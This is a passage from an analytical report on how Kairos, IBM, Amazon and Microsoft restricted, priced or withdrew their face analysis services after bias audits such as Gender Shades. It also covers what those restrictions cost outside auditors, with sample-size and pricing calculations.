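On present evidence, Kairos's need for money explains the switch to paid plans better than the audit does. The company's finances and its chief executive's stated plans support that explanation. The link to the audit rests mainly on timing, and Schwemmer's notice puts even the timing in doubt. The audit may have made free access seem less worth keeping, but Doval and her colleagues did not connect bias with the company's prices in their statements about it.

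### Effects on developers, customers and the company

Users without a budget lost the most. Schwemmer stopped maintaining his package and gave the apparent end of free access as a reason. He had asked users to cite the package in their publications, so he evidently expected some of them to be researchers. They could switch to a paid plan or another vendor, but he would no longer maintain the package their existing code relied on.

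Any developer willing to pay could go on using Kairos's service, and in October 2018 the company had already replaced the version that the retest found flawed. For Kairos, this weakens Raji and colleagues' argument that the restrictions there and at IBM were beneficial because they stopped developers from using "a product revealed to be flawed". A price also doesn't separate harmless uses from harmful ones. A shop could pay $99 a month to estimate its customers' gender, while a student checking such estimates might be put off by the cost.

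The switch to paid plans did not make the service more accurate for paying customers or give them new information about its accuracy. The February 2019 update went to both the web service and the on-premises version, so companies running their own copies could have learned something about their software from a test of the web service. When Raji and colleagues ran a new audit in October 2019, they tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, another image analysis vendor. They said they chose these three for the range of functions they offered, so the absence of Kairos is not evidence that the paywall kept them from testing it. Because they did not test Kairos, they could not check whether its new algorithm had reduced the errors found in 2018.

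It is unclear whether paid plans helped Kairos, because the company did not publish its revenue. Doval had reported double-digit growth in sign-ups for the web service in the three months before the February investment. That growth is weak evidence of higher income, since the sign-ups may have included people on free trials.

Kairos and Brackeen settled their lawsuits in 2019 and dropped all claims. By the time he returned in 2021 as chair of the scientific advisory board, all the employees and directors involved in his 2018 removal had left, according to Biometric Update's *Kairos developing ‘Bias API’ to address unequal biometrics performance*. His first decision was to have Kairos build a "Bias API" that other companies could use to detect and correct bias in their own algorithms. He hoped to sell it through the cloud services of Amazon and Google. Kairos would then have charged for a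 kind of test that Raji and Buolamwini had run on its service without being asked. The product is not among the services that Kairos listed in July 2026.

### Free calls return

By September 2025 Kairos was again offering a free account, with access to its "full suite of features" and no credit card required. In March 2026 Kairos' *Simple pricing that scales with your business* listed 1,000 free face recognition calls a month, twice the allowance of 2013. Identity verification, in which the software compares a selfie with an identity document, was priced separately, with 100 free calls and then a fee of $49 a month plus a charge per call. Customers had to request a quote for the on-premises version. The older page describing a trial with a credit card was still online in August 2026 and contradicted the new terms.

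The return of free calls is mild evidence against the idea that Kairos wanted to keep auditors out. But Kairos's main business had changed by then, and the function that the audits tested may no longer be part of it. The older page lists gender and ethnicity among the results the API returns, but its prices are out of date, and its list of features may be too. Kairos's July 2026 summary of its services, written for AI agents and human developers, includes age estimation but not gender. The feature comparison on the pricing page also omits gender. Kairos has probably stopped promoting gender estimates, but a developer with a free account could check with a single call whether the API still returns them.

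If it does, the allowance would cover a set the size of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark in two months. If it does not, an outsider could still use the free calls to test face matching, which the audits of 2017 and 2018 did not measure. An outsider could also test the 2026 summary's claim of "unbiased algorithms — unlike competitors with documented bias issues". The summary says that Kairos has tested its training data for accuracy across ethnicities, genders and age groups, but it gives no error rates. Neither the summary nor the pricing page mentions a limit on benchmarking. Any such limit would be in the terms of service, which an auditor should read before publishing results, even from a free account.

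## IBM removes face analysis from its public API

Kairos made outsiders pay for its service, but IBM stopped offering face analysis to the public altogether. In September 2019 it removed a call named "Detect faces" from Watson Visual Recognition. Besides detecting faces, the call produced the gender estimates that Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji had tested.

### Face analysis, not face recognition

Two of the main accounts of the removal describe it as a withdrawal of face recognition. Raji and colleagues wrote that IBM had removed its "facial recognition capabilities" from the public API, although their introduction distinguishes analysis from recognition. In *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM's facial recognition program*, an article for the business news site Quartz, Rivero (2020) wrote that developers could no longer simply buy access to IBM's "facial recognition tools".

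That description does not fit Detect faces, which by IBM's own account did not support general face recognition. The mistake makes the removal look like a limit on surveillance. In the summer of 2019, a shop could have used Detect faces to guess its customers' ages, but a police force could not have used it to match a suspect to a gallery of mugshots.

Until April 2018, the call also returned people's names, which brought it closer to recognition. Each name came with a confidence score and a place in what IBM called a knowledge graph, a tree of categories. (IBM's example for a picture of fruit runs from "fruit" through "apple" to "Granny Smith".) In the changelog of its JavaScript library, IBM (2024) listed the removal of all three as a "breaking" change, meaning that programs relying on the names would fail until someone rewrote them. IBM stopped guessing people's gender 17 months after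 it stopped naming them.

In September 2019 IBM removed the whole face analysis call, including the position of each face, so even developers who only wanted to count faces could no longer use it. Customers could still train their own classifiers on Visual Recognition with at least two sets of ten or more example pictures, and IBM's instructions did not exclude faces. Unless the terms of service forbade it, a customer could have tried to build a crude gender classifier from photographs of men and women. An outside auditor would have had no access to that classifier, because it would have belonged to the customer's account.

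### A million photographs from Flickr

IBM was still adding to Detect faces in January 2019, shortly before removing the function. On January 17, it released a version of its JavaScript library with a new option for the call that let developers receive the words "male" and "female" in other languages.

The same month, Raji and Buolamwini published their retest and IBM released Diversity in Faces, a million photographs meant to cover a wider range of people than earlier collections. IBM cited *Gender Shades* and said it hoped the photographs would "advance the study of fairness and accuracy in facial recognition technology", Rivero reported. IBM, like Kairos, had stressed the role of training data in face analysis errors, and more varied photographs were the obvious remedy if the data was at fault.

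IBM took the pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, where users had posted them under Creative Commons licences. These licences let strangers reuse a photograph on conditions such as crediting the photographer. They cover the photographer's copyright and don't require the consent of the person in the picture. In March 2019 Olivia Solon, a reporter at NBC News, revealed that IBM had not asked the photographers or their subjects for permission. Raji and colleagues accept that the images were open to public use, but object that nobody had agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

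Raji and colleagues had faced a version of the same problem in their own audit of October 2019. A balanced test needs as many pictures of a rarely photographed group as of any other, so it uses a larger share of that group's pictures. They took equal numbers of photographs of Black and white celebrities from a collection with 29,613 pictures labeled Black and 338,896 labeled white. By those counts, a picture of a Black celebrity was about eleven times as likely to end up in the test. They at least used public figures, as did Buolamwini and Gebru, who used parliamentarians. Many of the people on Flickr were presumably private individuals who did not know that a company was studying their faces.

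### When the call disappeared

Rivero wrote that IBM removed Detect faces "quietly", and the company's other notices support this. IBM's *2019 What's New* (2019), a week-by-week list of changes to its data science tools, includes the end of one small computing option and a new tool for Visual Recognition, but does not mention faces. IBM also did not mention Detect faces among the major changes to its JavaScript library that October.

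IBM apparently announced the removal in the release notes for Visual Recognition. Raji and colleagues cite those notes as they stood on 31 October 2019, and Rivero links to them. Both accounts give the month but not the day, and neither reports a reason from IBM. They seem to rely on the same notes, so they are not independent evidence for the date.

IBM publishes a Java library, ready-made code that programmers use to call the service. The library's reference page for version 8.1.0, *public class VisualRecognition*, lists functions for classifying images and training classifiers but none for detecting faces. IBM released that version on 27 November 2019, according to ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks software releases.

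Raji and Buolamwini later gave a different date, writing that IBM terminated its API endpoint, the web address that receives the calls, when it left the face recognition market in June 2020. Judging by the Java library, it is very unlikely that Detect faces was still an ordinary part of the public API by then. But a program written with an older version of the library could have kept sending photographs until IBM shut down the endpoint.

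In June 2020, IBM told Quartz by email that it had been gradually rolling back face recognition for existing clients "over the course of months". New developers probably lost access to Detect faces in September 2019, while some existing clients kept it for part or all of the next nine months. This is an inference, because in Rivero's account of the email IBM did not name Detect faces or say when the rollback began.

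### The audits, the dataset or the product line

Raji and colleagues present the removal, like Kairos's paywall, as a sign that audits have made companies wary. Rivero traces IBM's exit from face recognition "in part" to *Gender Shades*. He quotes Maria De-Arteaga, an AI ethics researcher, who credited Gebru, Buolamwini and Raji with starting the conversation when she described how computer scientists came to see the problem. But none of the people he quotes by name on the audits' influence worked on IBM's decision.

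In 2018, IBM updated the service within weeks of the first audit results, ran the benchmark itself, advertised its new error rate and then published a dataset for other researchers. These actions do not suggest that the audit frightened the company. The retest, which Raji and Buolamwini published in January 2019, is a more likely cause of the removal. It contradicted IBM's advertised improvement and showed that IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was about four times that of Face++ and eleven times that of Microsoft. Even so, IBM waited another eight months before removing the API call.

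The Flickr controversy came two months closer to the removal, and it was harder to fix. Retraining a model can lower its error rate, but it doesn't help people who object to the use of their photographs. Rivero traces the removal back to the audit through this controversy. If he is right, the audit prompted IBM to publish the dataset of photographs, the dataset led to the NBC report, and the report led to the removal.

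Closing Detect faces weakens that account because it did not answer the complaint: everyone's pictures stayed in the dataset. The version of the service that Raji and Buolamwini retested had also come out about eleven months before IBM published Diversity in Faces, so there is little reason to think that Detect faces depended on the dataset. IBM may have wanted to attract less attention to its work on faces, but the company has not publicly confirmed this.

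Product strategy is the third possible cause. IBM opened a test version of an object detection tool for Visual Recognition in mid-August 2019 and released the finished tool in mid-October. The tool let customers build models that find chosen objects in a picture. IBM removed the face call between those two dates and kept adding object-handling functions to the new version of the service that winter. IBM was therefore moving Visual Recognition from faces toward objects by the autumn of 2019. But it could have added objects and kept faces, so the new tool does not explain why it dropped them.

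IBM removed age estimates and plain face detection along with gender classification, which suggests that it no longer wanted to sell software for faces at all. If it had worried only about errors in gender classification, it could have deleted just the gender field, as it had deleted names in 2018. Stopping was also easier for IBM than for some competitors. Raji told Quartz that Microsoft and Amazon sold the technology to more clients.

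IBM most likely removed face analysis because the retest and the Flickr controversy, which came within about two months of each other, made the feature an embarrassment in a market where IBM trailed its rivals. The audits contributed directly to the retest and, through IBM's response to them, to the Flickr controversy. The link between the audits and the removal is therefore stronger than at Kairos, where the evidence suggests mainly a shortage of money. It still rests on the order of events, and an internal memo from the summer of 2019 could easily overturn it.

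### The public exit of June 2020

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress on 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. He said that the company no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition or analysis software, and that it opposed the use of any technology, including other vendors' face recognition, for mass surveillance, racial profiling and violations of basic human rights.

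IBM went further in its email to Quartz, saying, according to Rivero, that it no longer researched or developed face recognition tools, no longer marketed or sold them to any client, and did not use the technology itself. It would continue to develop software that detects objects, such as the software farm machines use to recognize crops.

The protests after Floyd's death probably determined when IBM spoke. But they cannot have caused the September 2019 removal or the rollback, which had already been going on for months, so Krishna was partly announcing what IBM had already done.

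The announcement had effects that the removal could not have had, because few people outside the field would have noticed a change in Visual Recognition's release notes. Buolamwini called it a "bold move" and asked IBM to give $1 million to organizations that fight discrimination in technology. Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University, expected people to cite the end of IBM's research as a sign that there was "something unsavory" about working on face recognition. Raji thought IBM's stance would make it easier for policymakers to push for rules binding Amazon and Microsoft.

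IBM later closed Visual Recognition altogether, including the custom classifiers. On 7 January 2021, it stopped letting customers create new instances (copies of the service set up for a particular account). It supported existing instances until 1 December 2021 and said it would delete any that remained on that day.

The closure is weak evidence of IBM's view of face analysis. IBM gave no reason in its notice, and by then it described the service as identifying "scenes and objects" and no longer listed faces. IBM was also dropping other Watson products. In March 2022 it deleted the code for Visual Recognition and four other services from its Java library, according to ecosyste.ms. The other services included Tone Analyzer and Personality Insights, which analyzed text.

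### The Home Office contract

In August 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had won a £54.7 million contract from the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing and immigration, for a platform that matches fingerprints and photographs of faces. Matching faces is face recognition in the strict sense, which Detect faces did not do. IBM was to start with fingerprints and add face matching later, first for immigration and then for law enforcement.

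IBM denied that the contract broke its 2020 promise. It said the platform would help the police and immigration services identify suspects using a database, and that nobody would use it for mass surveillance. The platform could not accept video, which a system needs to pick faces out of a crowd. The company repeated that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition.

IBM can defend the disputed contract on the exact wording of Krishna's letter, mainly the words "general purpose", which do not rule out a system that IBM builds for one customer and one task. Krishna also objected to particular uses of the technology, but matching a suspect's photograph against police records is not necessarily one of them.

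It is harder to reconcile with what IBM told Quartz, because a company that doesn't sell face recognition tools to any client cannot supply a face matching platform to a ministry. Rivero paraphrased IBM's email, however, so he may have left out a qualification. Either way, many people who read in June 2020 that IBM was abandoning face recognition would not have expected it to take on such work three years later.

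IBM closed a service that estimated gender and that outsiders could test. It later agreed to build a platform for the Home Office that could help the police identify suspects. Developers cannot open an account on that platform and send it test photographs, so outsiders cannot test it in the same way.

### Who gained from the removal

New developers could no longer use a service that had mislabeled the gender of about one in six darker-skinned women when Raji and Buolamwini retested it. Whether the removal helped the people whose photographs were analyzed depended on which services developers used instead. In October 2019, the month after the removal, Raji and colleagues tested three of the alternatives on their celebrity photographs. The table shows each service's accuracy at labeling gender and the gap between its most and least accurate results by subgroup. All three services were least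 accurate for darker-skinned women.

| Service | Correct gender labels, October 2019 (per cent) | Gap between subgroups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 99.94 | 0.25 |
| Amazon | 99.75 | 0.50 |
| Clarifai | 85.97 | 19.10 |

IBM's gap had been 16.71 points in August 2018, on different photographs. A developer who switched from IBM to Microsoft or Amazon probably got a much more accurate service, while one who switched to Clarifai may have got a less accurate one. IBM's withdrawal changed little for people who objected to classifying customers by gender at all, because the other three companies still sold gender estimates and a shop could switch to one of them.

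The removal also did little at first for people whose faces IBM's existing clients were processing. Raji and colleagues had warned that large customers might keep using a product after a vendor closed it to the public. IBM's email of June 2020 partly supports this warning, since IBM could only roll back a service that clients still had. It is not known how many clients there were or what they used the software for. IBM described it as face recognition, which Detect faces did not offer in 2019, so some of those clients may have had different software from the service that the auditors tested.

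The benefit to IBM is clearer. Once IBM had closed the API call, researchers without existing access could not publish new error rates for it, and in June 2020 the company won praise for an exit it had begun months earlier. But IBM could also no longer cite an outside test of the public service as proof of any improvement it had made to the model after August 2018.

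## What an outside auditor loses when access is closed or priced

Raji and colleagues saw the IBM and Kairos restrictions as a problem for anyone who audits in public. Naming the vendors and explaining the method puts pressure on the vendors and helps readers judge how far the results apply. But a vendor can use the same information to tune its product to the published test, and bad publicity may lead it to make the next audit harder to carry out.

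They think IBM and Kairos were right to stop developers from building on flawed software by closing access, but they object that large customers may still be running that software after outsiders have lost an easy way to test it. The people those customers photograph would then face the same errors as before, and fewer outsiders could measure those errors.

An auditor who left the vendors anonymous might keep that access, but would lose the pressure that naming them creates.

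### Updates and published figures

An audit describes one version of a service on one day. A vendor can replace the model behind an API without changing anything a customer would notice. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) tested three commercial services on each of 12 datasets of text, speech or face images in April 2020, and again a year later. Because the data stayed the same, they attributed the differences to the vendors' updates. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 pairings of service and dataset, and fell in some of those. IBM's speech recognition lost about seven points on a set of spoken digits, partly because it mistook "four" for "five" more often.

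Face services seem to change less. *HAPI* (2022), a collection of commercial services' answers from 2020 to 2022, shows almost no shift in how they labeled facial emotions, so in many years an auditor might repeat a face analysis test and find nothing new. But the updates that followed the 2017 audit cut the error for darker-skinned women by half or more, and outsiders could confirm this only by testing again.

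Chen and colleagues could measure the decline in IBM's speech service because IBM still sold it openly. If IBM changed the face software that some clients apparently kept until 2020, outsiders could not measure the effect that way.

Closed access also leaves a vendor's own figures unchecked. Raji and Buolamwini could challenge IBM's figure of 3.46 per cent, and discover the 99 per cent threshold behind it, because they could run the service themselves. Even an accurate figure can mislead, since error rates depend heavily on the photographs used. *Two-Face* (Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues, 2021) tested gender classification by Megvii's Face++ on several sets of photographs. On celebrity photographs, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups was 2.5 percentage points. On the Chicago Face Database, which contains 597 studio portraits with even lighting and neutral expressions,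 the gap was 21.25 points, and accuracy was lowest for Black women.

The Chicago set has only 104 Black women, so chance could move their error rate by about eight points either way, which is too little to explain the difference between the two results. Megvii could truthfully have advertised the celebrity result alone.

Amazon's results varied in a similar way. In October 2019 its service mislabeled gender in 0.25 per cent of Raji and colleagues' celebrity photographs. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021) found that in May 2021 the service mislabeled 9.1 per cent of unaltered frames from videos of actors who had stated their own gender. The service may have changed in the 19 months between the tests, but the harder pictures are a likelier explanation. An open API lets outsiders choose which pictures to test a service on.

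### Tasks that nobody has audited

For their October 2019 test, Raji and colleagues built CelebSET, which contains 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities. Each of the four subgroups has 20 people, with ten smiling and ten unsmiling pictures of each person. They used it to test five functions of the Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai services: estimating gender, estimating age, detecting a smile, naming the celebrity and finding the face.

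The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the best-served and worst-served subgroups. An age estimate counted as correct if it fell within an eight-year margin, to allow for Amazon returning a range of ages. The face detection score also depends on how accurately the service locates the face.

| Function | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
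| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Outsiders had already audited Microsoft and Amazon on gender, and the gaps there had almost disappeared. Microsoft's gap of 0.25 points amounts to one photograph out of the 400 in each subgroup. Those audits had not covered age, where both companies had gaps of more than 29 points and darker-skinned women fared worst. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test in public.

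The figures fit that explanation but do not establish it. Estimating an age is harder than choosing between two labels, and the earlier audits provide no age gaps for comparison. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had included, had a wide gap on gender but a narrower one on age. (Its age estimates were correct only 55 per cent of the time overall, so it served every group rather badly.)

CelebSET's 400 photographs of darker-skinned women show only 20 women, so a service that misjudged the ages of six of them in every picture would lose 30 points of accuracy on that group. The subgroups also differ in age. Microsoft did best on lighter-skinned women, who were on average five years younger than the darker-skinned women, and this may account for some of its gap. Age is a poor explanation for Amazon's gap, because Amazon did best on lighter-skinned men, whose average age was only two years higher.

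A developer could not have inferred the age gaps from the gender audits. A shop that used Microsoft's service to estimate its customers' ages might have concluded from the improved gender results that the whole product was now fair.

Access can also let an auditor see choices that error rates don't show. Clarifai let customers see the full list of celebrities its software could name, and Raji and colleagues estimated that about 75 per cent of those they could match to an ethnicity were white. The figure was 37 per cent for Microsoft, which had released a related dataset. Amazon did not disclose its list in any form, so the researchers could not make the same estimate for its service.

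Microsoft and Amazon still sold these functions in 2021, so Jaiswal and colleagues were able to repeat part of the CelebSET test. Gender accuracy had changed by less than one point at either company. Age accuracy had fallen by 17 points at Amazon and 21 at Microsoft, although the age gaps had narrowed to 19.25 and 16 points respectively.

The fall in age accuracy, which they call alarming, may come partly from the scoring. They accepted an estimate only if it was within four years of the true age. Raji and colleagues' "8-year acceptance margin" could mean eight years in either direction, which would be a much easier test. Scoring the new answers under both rules would show how much of the fall the stricter rule could explain.

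Jaiswal and colleagues also added digital grain to the celebrity photographs to imitate a common photo filter. Amazon's service detected a face in only 20 of the 1,600 grainy pictures. Microsoft's detected one in 683, and its gender gap grew from 1 to 36.25 points. The earlier audits had used clean portraits, so they could not have revealed this weakness.

### Sample size and cost

How much a price matters depends on how many photographs a test needs. Take Kairos's error rate of 22.5 per cent in August 2018, measured on the 271 darker-skinned women in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. If the service found every face, and if the photographs are treated as a random sample of similar portraits, the 95 per cent margin of error is:

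1.96 × √(0.225 × 0.775 ÷ 271) ≈ 0.050

The margin is about five percentage points, so the error rate on a larger collection of such portraits could plausibly be anywhere from 17.5 to 27.5 per cent. A test this size is enough to expose the problem, since Kairos made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

A fresh set of photographs is less useful for tracking gradual improvement. Suppose Kairos had then cut its error to 17.5 per cent, and an auditor measured it on a new set of 271 women. The margin of error on the difference between the two tests would be about 6.7 points, which is larger than the improvement. Reusing the original photographs would usually give a more precise comparison, but the Algorithmic Justice League no longer supplies them.

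The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it for darker-skinned women takes four times as many photographs of them, or 1,084. Enlarging the whole benchmark fourfold would bring it to 5,080 photographs. An auditor who mainly wants a better figure for darker-skinned women could add only 813 photographs of them and send 2,083 in total.

The table shows the cost of the original test and the fourfold test at one call per photograph, using the free allowance and paid rates that Kairos listed in March 2026.

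| Type of access | 1,270 calls | 5,080 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Free tier of 1,000 calls a month | $0, using two monthly allowances | $0, using six monthly allowances |
| Paid plan at $49 a month plus calls | about $75 | about $134 |
| Enterprise contract | by negotiation | by negotiation |

The paid plan includes 100 calls. After that, calls that compare two faces cost 3 cents each up to the 500th, 2 cents up to the 1,000th, 1.55 cents up to the 5,000th and 1.45 cents beyond that. The totals assume that each rate applies only to the calls within its band. The plan is for identity checks, so the totals are only a guide to what a paid gender test might cost. At the rate Amazon charged until late 2021, the larger test would have cost about $5.

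Using the free tier takes time instead of money. If the allowance renews on the first of each month, an auditor who starts on the last day of a month can send 1,270 photographs in two days. The 5,080 photographs would take just over four months. Kairos once issued two updates about four months apart, so a test that long could mix results from two versions.

Enterprise contracts have no public price. If a vendor charged a hypothetical minimum of $10,000, the smaller test would cost $7.87 per photograph and the larger one $1.97. Once the auditor has paid the minimum, extra photographs may cost nothing, and the main obstacle is getting a contract.

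Some research questions require far more calls. To test how well services handle blur, fog and other defects, Dooley and colleagues made 75 altered copies of each of 66,662 photographs. In May 2021 they sent the copies and originals, 5,066,312 images in total, to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The experiment cost $17,507.55, including about $4,270 each for Amazon and Microsoft. At 1.45 cents a call, sending the same images to one vendor would cost about $73,000, although such a large customer could presumably negotiate a discount.

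Chen and colleagues developed a sampling method that can reduce the auditor's bill. It sorts the test items by correct label and expected difficulty, then sends more items from the groups where the service's answers vary most. With two possible labels and an error rate e, a group's share of the calls is proportional to its size times √(2e(1 − e)). That square root is about 0.59 for an error rate of 22.5 per cent and 0.14 for one of 1 per cent. For two groups of equal size with those error rates, the auditor would send about four photographs from the first for every one from the second.

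In experiments, the method needed up to 90 per cent fewer calls than random sampling to measure a change equally well. But it needs an earlier measurement to compare with, and the auditor still has to collect and label a large pool of items.

Even a research group with a small budget could afford to repeat a gender audit at these listed prices. Price becomes a barrier for people with no budget, for experiments that need millions of calls, and when a vendor sells only through large contracts. Removal is a greater barrier because auditors cannot pay to test a function that the vendor no longer offers. Auditors also cannot test a contract-only service if the vendor refuses them as customers.

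### Who can test, and who knows about it

Some auditors will not pay for access. In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025) tested whether commercial services work as well on people with Down syndrome as on others. They considered only services that offered some free calls, estimated both age and gender, and did not keep the images for other uses. Amazon's and Clarifai's were the only two that qualified.

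The researchers rejected Cognitec's FaceVACS because it required payment, and Face++ because it required payment and kept images indefinitely. Microsoft no longer offered gender recognition, and IBM had discontinued Visual Recognition. Closures, prices and the researchers' own privacy rule reduced a list of well-known services to two.

The test used 400 photographs, half of them of people with Down syndrome. Both services labeled gender correctly for 85 per cent of the men and boys with Down syndrome, compared with 94 per cent (Amazon) and 97 per cent (Clarifai) of the other men and boys. Both also tended to mistake adults with Down syndrome for children.

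A test that size would have cost less than a dollar at Amazon's old rates. Rondina and colleagues do not explain why they insisted on free calls, but they also lacked the resources to take their own photographs. A team with so few resources may have to leave out any vendor that charges, and in this case the omitted vendors were not tested on a group that earlier audits had ignored.

When access is restricted, a vendor can also learn who is testing its software. Buolamwini and Gebru finished their 2017 test months before they contacted the companies, so the companies had no reason to prepare for it. A customer who negotiates a contract will probably have to explain how they plan to use the software. Microsoft has required this for parts of its face service since 2022, and customers must renew their approval periodically, according to *Privacy in Responsible AI* (2025).

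A vendor that knows about a test in advance could refuse access, forbid the auditor to publish, or improve the product just before the test begins. There is no public evidence that IBM or Kairos did any of these things. But an auditor who will need the vendor's approval for later tests has a reason to soften the report. Early contact can also help, since the vendor can point out a wrong setting before the auditor publishes.

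### The case for restricting access

Audits are meant to prevent harm, and withdrawing a bad product can do that directly. It would have made little sense for IBM to keep Detect faces open mainly so researchers could continue measuring its mistakes.

Raji and colleagues argue that gender classification can do harm even when the label is right, because it can reinforce stereotypes and excludes people who do not fit either label. They warn auditors against making harmful tasks seem normal by helping vendors perform them more evenly across groups. On this view, IBM should not have been selling gender classification, and another round of gender tests might have helped it do so.

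This defence is convincing when a vendor withdraws the product from everyone, because outsiders then have no system in use to test. It is weaker when existing clients keep the software, and it hardly applies to a paywall.

Open face software is also available to people who want to misuse it. Buolamwini and Gebru mention researchers who claimed to infer men's sexuality from photographs, and a company, Faception, whose software could supposedly detect a propensity for crime or terrorism. Ready-made tools can make such projects easier. Jaiswal and colleagues noted that Face++ offered ethnicity estimates and beauty scores alongside age and gender in 2021.

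The risk of abuse is a good reason to restrict face matching and ethnicity estimates, which someone could use to track a person or single out a minority. It is a weaker reason to close Detect faces, since a stalker gains little from software that guesses the gender of someone in a photograph. Checking each customer's purpose is a better safeguard than charging for access, but it also lets the vendor learn who the auditors are.

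It seems reasonable to expect a vendor that advertises its accuracy to sell test calls at its normal rates and let the buyer publish the results. People who appear in the photographs cannot easily check the vendor's claims, so they depend on someone else to run the test. Vendors can fairly charge for calls, since each one uses computing power and Kairos had come close to running out of money, but these reasons don't justify refusing to sell access.

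A public API may also differ from the software that large customers run. Those customers may use an older version, set their own confidence threshold or have a copy on their own servers. A single API can also offer several models. In 2021 Microsoft let customers choose among three face detection models, and Dooley and colleagues picked the newest, which did not return age or gender, although an older one did. If the public and private versions differ greatly, auditors lose less than it seems when the public one closes.

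Raji and colleagues accept that testing outputs is only part of a proper audit. They cite research on taxation in Australia and Malaysia, where companies paid more of their tax after auditors examined both their accounts and how the companies prepared them. Someone inside IBM could have examined how it collected its photographs, which no API call would reveal. But such an inspection needs the vendor's cooperation or a legal power to enter, while Buolamwini and Gebru needed only customer accounts for their audit.

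Public and private versions can also have much in common, as Kairos's shared update of February 2019 suggests. If a vendor closes the web service, customers with on-premises copies may be the only outsiders who can run the test, and they can keep the results private.

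## How Amazon and Microsoft restricted face services after 2020

Amazon and Microsoft left their face services open when IBM and Kairos restricted theirs in 2019, but later imposed limits too. In June 2020 Amazon stopped police departments from using its face matching in criminal investigations. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire its estimates of gender, age and emotion, and customers would need its approval to match faces. Anyone with an Amazon account can still test Amazon's face matching, but few researchers are likely to qualify to test Microsoft's.

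### Amazon's pause on police use

Amazon announced its pause on 10 June 2020, two days after IBM told Congress it had left the general market for face recognition. Fortune (2020) reported that the pause would last a year, which Amazon hoped "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". Civil rights groups and some Amazon investors had urged the company to stop selling the technology to police. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had found that Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress to mug shots.

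In May 2021, Amazon extended its one-year pause on police use of its facial recognition software "until further notice", a month before the pause was due to end, according to The Verge's *Amazon extends ban on police use of its facial recognition software*.

The moratorium is still in force. Under the service terms that AWS (2026) updated on 11 May, police departments may not use Rekognition's face comparison feature in connection with criminal investigations, but they may use it to look for missing persons. The moratorium does not mention face analysis, so a detective may still use Rekognition to estimate the gender of someone in a photograph. Buolamwini had warned in 2019 that police could use such estimates to narrow a search.

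The same terms set rules for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence before the agency acts on a match, and the agency must publish a description of how it uses face recognition. Except in an emergency, it may not keep a particular person under sustained surveillance without a warrant or a similar independent review. AWS presumably does not count all agencies that investigate crime as police departments, because these rules would have little purpose if the moratorium covered them all. It also links to an FBI statement as an example of public disclosure. After the US Department of Justice published a disclosure about the FBI and Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that nothing in it indicated a violation of the moratorium and that Rekognition has many functions unrelated to faces.

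Charles Forrest, a former employee, alleges in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to police in the UK. Amazon maintains that it has kept the moratorium worldwide, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to run face recognition on pictures of Palestinians. The newspaper relied on leaked documents and military sources, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. The moratorium applies to police, so it would not cover the military's use.

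Outsiders cannot check allegations like these by sending test photographs to the API, because such tests can show how often a service is wrong but not who else is using it.

### Testing Rekognition under the current terms

Researchers can still use Rekognition as ordinary customers, and Rondina's team and Ferreira and Valença did so for their audits of 2025 and 2026. AWS expressly allows customers to run benchmarks and disclose the results. An outside group could also repeat the ACLU's mug shot test, because the moratorium applies to police departments, not to a type of search.

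A customer who runs a benchmark must give AWS everything it needs to replicate the test. This condition would have addressed Amazon's complaint in 2019 that it could not reproduce the researchers' results, but it also makes it easier for AWS to tune its product to the test.

Unless a customer opts out, AWS may also store the images that Rekognition processes and use them to improve the service. An auditor who plans to repeat a test should therefore opt out before sending the first image.

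Customers are also responsible for getting any consent the law requires from the people in their images. AWS's *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms* (2024) add conditions for customers subject to biometric privacy laws, such as Illinois's. An auditor who used photographs of public figures, as the earlier audits did, might first need legal advice.

Amazon closed Rekognition's streaming video and bulk image analysis features to new customers on 30 April 2026. Accounts that had used them in the previous 12 months kept access, and the change did not affect other features, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*. A new auditor can still send photographs one at a time, so the change does not limit a test like *Gender Shades*. To test the service on live video, the auditor would have to split the video into single frames, an alternative AWS suggests to customers.

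### Microsoft retires seven estimates

On 11 June 2020, a day after Amazon announced its police ban, Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until the country had "strong regulation, grounded in human rights". Microsoft's ban still applies, and customers must agree to it when they set up the face service. Microsoft also forbids police anywhere in the world to use real-time face recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. Both companies were waiting for legislation, which lawmakers were still proposing more than six years later. In September 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reported on a reintroduced bill that would require explicit authorization from Congress for federal biometric systems.

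Microsoft's changes in June 2022 affected far more customers. The company retired its face service's estimates of emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers could not use them from 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

In its announcement, Microsoft said that work on emotion had raised privacy questions, that experts did not agree on what "emotions" are, and that the link between expression and feeling did not hold across regions and groups of people. It also argued that open access to any of these estimates allowed misuse, including stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. Microsoft gave no error rates and named no outside audit.

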